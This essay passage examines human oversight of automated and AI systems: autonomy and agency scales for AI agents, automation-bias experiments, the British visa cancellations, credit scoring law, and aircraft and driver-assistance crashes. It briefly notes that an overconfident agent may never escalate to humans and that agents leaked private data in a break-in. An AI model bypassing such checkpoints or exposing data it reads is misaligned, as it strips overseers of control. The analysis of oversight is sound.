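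At A3 on Zheng and colleagues' permission scale, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible or come with some way of limiting the damage. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. This seems right, because a manager's approval of a mistaken payment does not make the money easier to recover.

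Safin and Balta use Feng and colleagues' roles to measure autonomy and add a second scale for *agency*, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect. A level 1 agent can only work with text that someone gives it. A level 2 agent can use safe local tools, and a level 3 agent can read outside sources. A level 4 agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as adding a draft note to a case file, while a level 5 agent can make changes that are hard to undo, such as submitting a legal filing or paying a bill.

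Safin and Balta argue that the more independently an agent works, the less chance humans have to correct it, and so the less it should be able to do. One of their examples is a monitor that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings but cannot alter any official record. Another is a tool that can send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each one. The monitor is much more autonomous, yet a single error by the tool could do more damage. An agent that completed a whole procurement process unaided would combine both risks. They think such agents could be the most valuable and are the hardest to justify.

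They also distinguish two ways of bringing a human back in. A *checkpoint* is a pause at a fixed step, however confident the agent is. In an *escalation*, the agent decides when to ask for help, much as LookOut did. Escalation interrupts people less, but an overconfident agent may never escalate, so a checkpoint is safer for an action that people know in advance will be hard to undo.

Safin and Balta's agency scale ranks reading outside sources below making reversible changes, because an agent that only reads cannot corrupt a record. This ranking is questionable, since nobody can undo the disclosure of private data to an outsider, and the break-in at Hugging Face was harmful partly because the agents read such data. Safin and Balta recognise that privacy law limits what an agent may access, but an organisation using their scale would need to consider separately whether the agent could reveal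 what it reads.

### What a single number hides

Johnson and colleagues argue that a single level of autonomy does not show who does which part of a task or what each party needs from the other. Sheridan and Verplank limited their table of levels, in its title, to "a single elemental decisive step", but researchers later applied it to whole teams of people and machines. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

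The order of the levels can also mislead, because a program at a low level can make more important decisions than one at a higher level. If a hiring program reduces 1,000 applications to ten and a manager picks one, the program is only at level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it narrows the options. But it has rejected 990 people, and the manager may never learn who they were. A program that automatically thanks each applicant and then informs the manager is at level 7, although it decides nothing important.

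Johnson and colleagues point out that "autonomy" can mean working without help or being free from someone else's control. A computer that can perform every part of a job, but does so only when a person tells it to, is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second. A middling score on the ten-level scale would not show either fact.

How autonomous a system is also depends on how one defines the task. In the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles, some entrants could follow a road but not deal with traffic. They were "semi-autonomous" at completing the course but fully autonomous at following an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough, so a claim about autonomy means little without a specified task.

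Johnson and colleagues instead propose listing, for each step, what the human and the computer do and what each needs from the other. Someone who approves an action, for example, needs to know the reasons for it and how confident the computer is. Two nurses might both use a level 5 dosing system, which acts only with their approval. If one sees "13.2 milligrams" and the other sees "13.2 milligrams for a patient weighing 132 kilograms", only the second has been shown the error. Blaming the first nurse would be much less fair than blaming the second, even though the level of autonomy is the same.

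Defenders of levels can reply that a rough shared scale is better than none. Zheng and colleagues say that without one, organisations struggle to reason consistently about oversight, acceptable risk and accountability. Their reviewers include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers, and they may ignore a scheme that is too complicated. Levels also help designers see the choices between full human and full machine control. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes how researchers had treated each task as belonging either to the human or to the machine, then turned to intermediate levels to keep operators involved and aware of what was happening.

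The evidence that levels predict how people will behave is weaker. In an exchange with Kaber, a fellow researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to move from artificial experiments to the problems that designers of real systems face. A scale can still be useful for recording who is supposed to do what, even if it can't predict whether they will.

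Soder and colleagues argue that a scale of autonomy levels can help courts work out how much control each person had, and so how much care to expect from them. But their own five-level scale shows how hard it is to draw the line. In their summary, responsibility begins moving from users to developers at level 3, while in their main text it stays with the user at level 3 and moves at level 4. Their levels also combine who controls an agent with how broad its tasks are and what it can access, so an agent with a narrow task and no supervision has no obvious place on the scale.

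Feng and colleagues also hope that levels will encourage safer design. If the law expected more care from the makers of level 5 agents, developers might choose a lower level, for instance by requiring approval for financial transactions. But a developer could qualify for the lower level by adding an approval button that users press without reading what they are approving. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do the same, and they consider the risks similar.

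## Decision support: harm through advice that people follow

When a program only gives advice, people usually treat the person who accepts it as the one who decided, like the nurse in the hospital example. But that person has little control if they cannot check the advice independently or could lose their job for rejecting it. To an observer, accepting advice after checking it carefully also looks the same as accepting it blindly.

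### The British visa cancellations

Britain requires some visa applicants to pass an English test. In February 2014 the BBC showed organised cheating at two test centres working for Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American nonprofit. Stand-ins were taking the speaking test for candidates. ETS then ran voice-recognition software over its recordings to find voices that appeared under more than one name. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, cancelled visas based on the results.

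Hoffmann treats this as a failure of human oversight. She says the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have made reviewers doubt it, but they still ruled more than half of the recordings invalid. She suspects *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, and *anchoring*, in which people start from the machine's answer and don't move far from it.

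The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives different figures. The software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. Two trained listeners independently checked each match. They confirmed 58% and rejected the 42% where there was at least some doubt. ETS then looked at the overall pattern at each test centre and reclassified some results to fit it. The 97% is the share of British tests that ETS ultimately labelled "invalid" (58%) or "questionable" (39%).

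The listeners rejected 42% of the machine's findings, so they were not simply approving whatever it produced. The Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022), a decision by senior immigration judges, records that the listeners had earlier confirmed over 80% of about 33,000 flags. If the figures are comparable, they confirmed fewer than 30% of later flags.

Nobody measured how often the listeners were wrong. They knew before they listened that the software had judged each pair of recordings a match. ETS could have tested them by mixing in pairs that it knew came from different people, but it used no control group and ran no pilot for this test. An expert hired by the National Union of Students thought that listeners doing such work could be wrong up to 30% of the time. The Home Office's expert put wrongful findings well below 1%. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot for a similar test and argued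 that the listeners' many rejections would have reduced it further. But those rejections would protect innocent people only if the listeners rejected the right matches. The 42% rejection rate is also hard to reconcile with the pilot's 2% error rate. Either the software did much worse than in the pilot, or the listeners rejected many correct matches.

The Upper Tribunal found the process reliable, with a false positive rate of perhaps 1% and possibly 3%. At those rates, between about 340 and 1,000 of the 33,663 British tests classed as invalid would be mistakes. The tribunal gave weight to the criminal trials of people who ran the centres. At one centre, a spreadsheet showed a second name in brackets, probably a stand-in's, beside 145 of 795 tests. The judges also thought ETS had no motive to exaggerate fraud in its own tests. The Upper Tribunal (2024) again called such evidence from ETS strong.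 If these judges are right, the listeners mostly agreed with the software because it was mostly correct, not because of automation bias.

Even a correct match does not prove that the candidate cheated. It shows that one voice appears under two names, but the recording may have been attached to the wrong candidate, or the candidate may not have agreed to the fraud. One witness at the trials, who spoke good English, said a woman sat down beside her and insisted on taking the test for her despite her protests. The accusation against her would have been unfair even if the software and both listeners were right about the recording.

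The Home Office made the decisions that harmed people, and it did much less checking than the listeners. It sent five civil servants, none with expertise in voice recognition, to the United States to see how ETS worked. For two years it revoked the visa of anyone it could identify as having an invalid test, without commissioning an expert review. The High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026) puts the number of refusals and cancellations at over 40,000. This exceeds the number of invalid tests, perhaps because one person could receive several decisions. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left Britain, around 2,500 of them by force, although the National Audit Office cautions that some may have left for unrelated reasons.

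People with invalid or questionable results won about 40% of their first appeals. Many won on other grounds, such as their right to family life, so this figure is not an error rate. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost, and found that the appellant had proved their innocence in 17% of them and that cheating was not proven in another 57%. In June 2026, according to Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office*, the High Court barred the Home Office from repeating fraud allegations that the claimants had already defeated before a tribunal. The chambers' barristers acted for the claimants.

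### Following a score out of fear

NarxCare, an American program, uses a prescription database to score each patient's risk of opioid misuse and overdose. Its maker says the score should inform doctors' decisions, not replace them. But many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann describes doctors who rely heavily on the scores because they are afraid of losing their licences. Some patients with chronic pain or several serious illnesses have had trouble getting medicine they need.

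A doctor in this position may not trust the score at all. Suppose she is sure that a high-scoring patient has cancer pain and is not misusing his pills. If she is right, prescribing will relieve his pain but gain her nothing, and if he overdoses, there will be a record that she ignored a warning. Refusing carries little risk for her, even if it harms him. Better information about the score's accuracy would help a doctor who trusts it too much, but this doctor needs protection from punishment when she overrides it for good reasons.

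Hoffmann does not estimate how many doctors behave this way. She reports that prescriptions have fallen overall, but American authorities were discouraging opioids in many other ways during the same years, so the program's effect is hard to isolate.

In criminal courts, judges make the final decision and are free to ignore a risk score. COMPAS, a program that American courts used in bail and sentencing, predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. After an appeal reduced one man's sentence, the judge admitted that the COMPAS score had influenced him to give the original, harsher sentence. Such admissions are rare, and most people who follow a score probably could not say how much it influenced them.

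### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans on a standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

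Experience therefore helped, but not enough to make the radiologists a dependable safeguard. In a clinic, radiologists might take more care because they are deciding about real patients. But they would also see far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and people who rarely see a system fail have less reason to look for failures.

Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors saw its ordinary advice, and the others saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores were 85% with the ordinary advice and 73% with the flawed advice. If the errors lowered scores only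 on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 24 percentage points.

Some obvious remedies can backfire. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations of an AI's output sometimes made these biases worse, apparently by making the output more convincing. Other research found that people who knew little about AI relied on it more, but those who knew a lot tended to distrust it too much, which also made their decisions less accurate.

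People can also fail to benefit from good advice. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered. The study used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best. Better models may ask for missing details more reliably, but testing a model alone would still not show how well people do with it.

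### Whether people and AI do better together

People usually give a human the final decision because they expect human and machine to catch each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this idea in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

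On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. A hospital's doctors could therefore get better results with a diagnostic program than without it, but worse results than the program would get alone.

The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. The combination outperformed people alone when they were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also recognise bad advice, while people who are worse than the AI tend to overrule it in the wrong cases. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as diagnosing a scan or spotting a fake review. Tasks that involved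 creating something, such as writing, showed signs of a gain, but far fewer experiments had studied them.

The AI systems in these experiments are old by the standards of 2026. As systems improve, the AI will do better alone on more tasks, and a human check on those tasks may do harm on average. But a reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy might still prevent a few disastrous errors, and experiments that count every mistake equally would not detect this benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues' results support testing what a reviewer contributes before relying on one, but they don't justify removing people in general.

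### Measuring the human contribution

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate a person's causal responsibility, meaning how much they contribute to what a system does, not how much they are to blame. The calculation uses *entropy*, information theory's measure of how uncertain an outcome is.

Suppose a machine recommends approving or refusing each of a long series of loans, and a clerk makes the final decision. If half the loans end in approval and one has no other information, the next decision is as uncertain as a coin toss. Its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. If the clerk approves every loan, the next decision is certain and its entropy is 0. In between, entropy depends on the probability *p* of approval:

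**H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)**

If *p* is 0.95, for example, H is about 0.29.

Call the machine's recommendation Y and the clerk's final decision Z. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before one knows what the machine recommended. H(Z given Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the model, any remaining uncertainty must come from the human, so Douer and Meyer define

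**human responsibility = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)**

The score ranges from 0, when the recommendation completely determines the decision, to 1, when the two are unrelated. The following scores apply if the machine recommends approval half the time.

| What the clerk does | Score |
|---|---|
| Ignores the machine and flips a coin | 1 |
| Departs from the machine at random in 20% of cases | 0.72 |
| Departs at random in 5% of cases | 0.29 |
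| Departs at random in 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| Approves the machine's choice without looking | 0 |
| Checks every case and agrees, because the machine is right | 0 |
| Always does the opposite of what the machine recommends | 0 |

A clerk who overrules the machine in one case out of twenty scores 0.29, not 0.05, because even occasional departures make the outcome much harder to predict. The scores therefore can't be read as percentages of decisions.

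Extreme cases show the measure's limits. The coin-flipper gets the maximum score, although no applicant would want him as a safeguard. The expert who checks every recommendation scores 0, the same as the clerk who checks none, although only she would have stopped a bad one. The contrary clerk also scores 0, although he reverses every recommendation, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict his decision. If a clerk approves every loan regardless of the recommendation, H(Z) is 0 and the score is undefined.

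These results arise because entropy measures how much the outcomes vary once the machine's output is known. It doesn't measure whether the human was wise to depart from that output, or what the human would have done if the machine had made a mistake. Planting errors in the output, as in the radiology experiment, would distinguish the expert from the careless clerk within a day.

The measure also requires a stable system, observed for long enough to estimate the probabilities. If a clerk becomes more trusting over time, a single figure for the whole year will be misleading. Douer and Meyer's main example is an automated weapon whose operator can approve or stop each attack. For this example, they also assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows exactly how accurate the machine is, has a separate source of information about each target, and values the possible outcomes in the same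 way as the designers.

Even under these favourable conditions, the operator's contribution is often small. The operator's score falls below 0.2 when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from lookalikes, and is close to 0 when the machine is more than three times as good. A rational operator in that position defers to the machine because deferring gives better results. A low score therefore doesn't show automation bias, since an unbiased operator would get one too.

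If the operator and the machine's designers disagree strongly about how bad a mistaken attack would be, the operator relies less on the machine and the score can rise to 0.4 or 0.5, even when the machine is three times as good. Because the model ignores time, an operator who must approve each attack can get the same score as one who can only stop it. In practice, an operator with five seconds to object has much less influence than one whose approval the machine must wait for.

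The visa case shows how the measure can be useful despite its faults. On the National Audit Office's figures, the ETS listeners would score about 0.86 if Y is the software's flag and Z is whether they confirmed a match. Most of the uncertainty about their verdict remained after the software had flagged a test. A high score does not mean that their verdicts were correct, since listeners who guessed could have scored just as high. For the Home Office, Y is the label from ETS and Z is whether it took action for fraud. Among people it could identify, an "invalid" label led to cancellation almost automatically and a "questionable" one did not, so the ministry's score would be close to 0. By this measure, the listeners contributed far more to the outcome than the officials with legal authority over the visas.

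Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not by itself give that human real influence over outcomes. Their measure supports this conclusion well. Designers can also use it to compare two arrangements before building either, and it can show an organisation that its reviewers almost never change anything. It cannot settle whether a particular person deserves blame for a particular decision, because it averages over many cases. A reviewer with a score of 0.05 may still have had all the information she needed to refuse in the case that went wrong.

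### When a score counts as the decision

European courts have had to decide whether a company that only supplies a score is making a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then they can generally demand human intervention and contest the decision.

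SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It explained the method in general terms but treated the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan. The lender could say that an employee made the final choice, so neither company would have been making a solely automated decision.

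In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in the *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* case. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to ask the bank to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't.

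Under the ruling, the influence of the advice matters more than who formally acts on it. The ruling does not treat every score as a decision, and it gives no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as one. Lenders' records could help show how heavily they do rely on scores. If refusals follow almost perfectly from the scores, Douer and Meyer's measure will be close to 0, which suggests heavy reliance. But the measure would also be close to 0 for a bank that examined every application thoroughly and happened to refuse the same people for its own reasons, as some banks might. To distinguish the two cases, a court would have to look at applications where the score was poor but the rest of the file was good.

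## Autopilots, driver assistance and driverless cars

Unlike a credit score, which has no effect until a lender uses it, an aircraft's autopilot can fly for hours by itself while the pilots watch for problems. Supervised automation has a long record in aircraft and a shorter one in cars, and data recorders let investigators reconstruct many crashes almost second by second. Most of the aircraft systems follow fixed rules and are not AI in the modern sense, but accidents involving them showed what happens when a human supervisor is unprepared, long before self-driving cars existed.

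### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Airbus had designed the autopilot to disconnect when the speed readings disagreed, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night, while the captain was resting. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

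The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. Reliable speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped while the stall was at its worst, because the computers rejected the readings it depended on when the measured speed was very low. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

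France's accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew had mishandled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall. They also pointed to earlier decisions by other people. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Other crews had already reported ice in tubes of the same type, but Air France had only just begun replacing them. The aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the co-pilots had simply kept the nose and engine power about where they were.

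### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Air France crew received control when they weren't ready for it, whereas the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to struggle against software for control. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a program that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail. Each aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

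On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS reacted to a stall that wasn't happening and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer, who could not keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had little chance of working out what was pushing the nose down.

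After that crash, Boeing told airlines how to cut power to the motor that moves the tail. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did this in March 2019, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing's safety analysis relied on the pilots to counter such a fault and assumed they would respond within about four seconds. In 2020, investigators for a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, years before the crashes, and had judged the result catastrophic.

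Nobody at Boeing intended the crashes, but the company's statements to its regulator raise a separate question of intent. Boeing wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let pilots of older 737s move to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA by concealing that MCAS could now operate at low speeds. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against the company at the government's request, after a further settlement.

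If Boeing's admissions are right, its employees deliberately deceived the FAA but did not intend the deaths. The plan to save on training did not require anyone to die, and a crash would ruin it. Whether Boeing was reckless about the deaths is harder to decide, because different people knew different things. The employees who misled the FAA may not have known how the test pilot had done in the simulator, and the engineers who relied on a single sensor may not have known what their colleagues were telling the FAA. A company can therefore create a serious risk without any one employee consciously disregarding it.

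### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Airbus and Boeing both relied on pilots to take over when the automation failed. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this is a poor plan. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator must then handle the situations the designers could not foresee or solve, without the practice that routine work used to provide. After years of watching a machine, an operator may be close to a beginner at doing its job by hand. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they learn so little on the job.

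She also doubted that people could keep watching properly. Laboratory studies had found that even motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes. *Automation complacency* is the decline in attention among people monitoring a system that usually works. A complacent pilot isn't looking at the instruments when they go wrong, whereas a radiologist with automation bias looks at the scan and agrees with the wrong grade.

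Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the effect in a simple flight simulator. People steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in if it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it changed every ten minutes. People who only had to watch the gauges did well in both conditions. So the faults were easy enough to see, but people with other work to do stopped checking a system that behaved consistently.

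Later evidence only partly supports Bainbridge's claim about lost practice. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. This fits Air France 447, where the crew's failure to understand the situation mattered at least as much as their handling of the controls.

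Driver complacency can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes ten dangerous errors per million miles, and drivers fail to correct 5% of them. The result is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 crashes per million miles. The manufacturer then reduces the errors to one per million miles, but drivers relax so much that they miss half of them. The crash rate is now 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as before. An investigator who examined each crash separately would find an inattentive driver every time, and might never notice that the better system had made drivers less attentive.

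### Less than a second's warning

Driver assistance brought this problem to people without a pilot's training. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road, which makes it a level 2 system on the SAE scale. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the impact.

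Hardly anyone could act on such a warning in time. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when prompted. They were under no pressure to hurry, and people react faster in an emergency, but a driver who is looking elsewhere still has to see the danger and decide what to do.

Some critics suspected that Tesla made Autopilot switch off just before a crash so that the company could claim it was not in use. The timing alone does not show this, since a system that recognises a problem late may also shut down late. Switching off would not hide the crash from NHTSA either, because companies must report serious crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The handover came too late to help an inattentive driver, but an attentive one could usually have done something, because the scene ahead would have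 been visible for about eight seconds on average in the crashes where NHTSA had video.

NHTSA criticised Autopilot's design as well as the drivers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and degree of control over the car encouraged them to trust it. NHTSA also considered the name "Autopilot" misleading, and noted that other manufacturers generally used more cautious words such as "assist". Tesla responded with a voluntary recall, but still did not restrict Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for. NHTSA later counted 20 crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate.

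### The Uber test car and the moral crumple zone

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself, with an employee on board to monitor it, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the earlier observations it needed to predict her path. By the time it recognised that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car reacted, so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden braking. The alert therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

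The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Investigators found a television programme was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it, and was reading work messages on another device. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

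The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is the human nearest a failed system, who takes the blame despite having had little control, and so protects the system's makers and reputation. Elish developed the idea from the crash of Air France 447 and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In her view, public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes and neglected the systems that had made those mistakes likely.

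Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had more control than the Lion Air pilots, because she could have braked at any time, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had recently reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, seldom checked recordings of its drivers, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. It asked one person to watch a car drive the same streets for hours, the task Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

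The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, but only Vasquez was held criminally responsible for a failure she shared with the company. Even if she deserved her conviction, she may also have taken some of Uber's blame.

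### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while Autopilot kept steering. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo, who was on a date with her, was severely injured.

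The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot shut down about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brakes.

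Tesla had data on McGee's past inattention. After repeated warnings, a Tesla would give the driver a "strikeout" and disable Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by putting the car into park and back into drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. On the day of the crash, he had already received one and was one warning away from another. The record does not show that anyone at Tesla examined his strikeouts, and the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

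McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Both statements can be true, because people may know they are responsible for checking a machine and still rely on it. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, and had compared a person who intervenes to an old-fashioned lift operator. There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's claims.

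McGee settled a separate lawsuit, so Tesla was the only defendant when the case went to trial in July 2025. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). In August the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* describes. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, added $200 million and brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

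The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have included three features:

- a restriction that stopped Autopilot from working on roads for which Tesla had not designed it;
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for objects outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. One of their experts thought that a longer suspension after a strikeout would have prevented the crash.

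In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said that he was speeding and looking at the floor with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Tesla had told drivers in the owner's manual to use automatic steering only on highways and roads with limited access, and to stay fully attentive. It argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that punishing manufacturers for this would discourage them from introducing such features.

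The claim that no other car could have stopped is a good answer to the complaint about braking, but a weaker one to the complaints about whether McGee should have been able to use Autopilot on that road or on that day. Tesla could have extended a suspension it already imposed without inventing a new kind of car. The plaintiffs had more trouble showing that such a change would have made a difference. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, that disabling it would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars, so nobody could say how large δ was in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms.

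The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, adds that the jury judged a 2019 car with hindsight. Florida law requires juries to consider what was technically possible when the product was made, and the three missing features were not standard then. The groups point out that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance. But the danger was already known. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond. Tesla's lawyers say NHTSA later rejected the recommendations.

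Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The appeal will test the punitive damages, for which Florida requires clear proof of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Florida's Supreme Court has described the standard for manufacturers as reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. Tesla considers the facts of the two cases practically the same. If the federal appeal court agrees, it could find that Tesla was not reckless but still owes compensation for a defective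 design.

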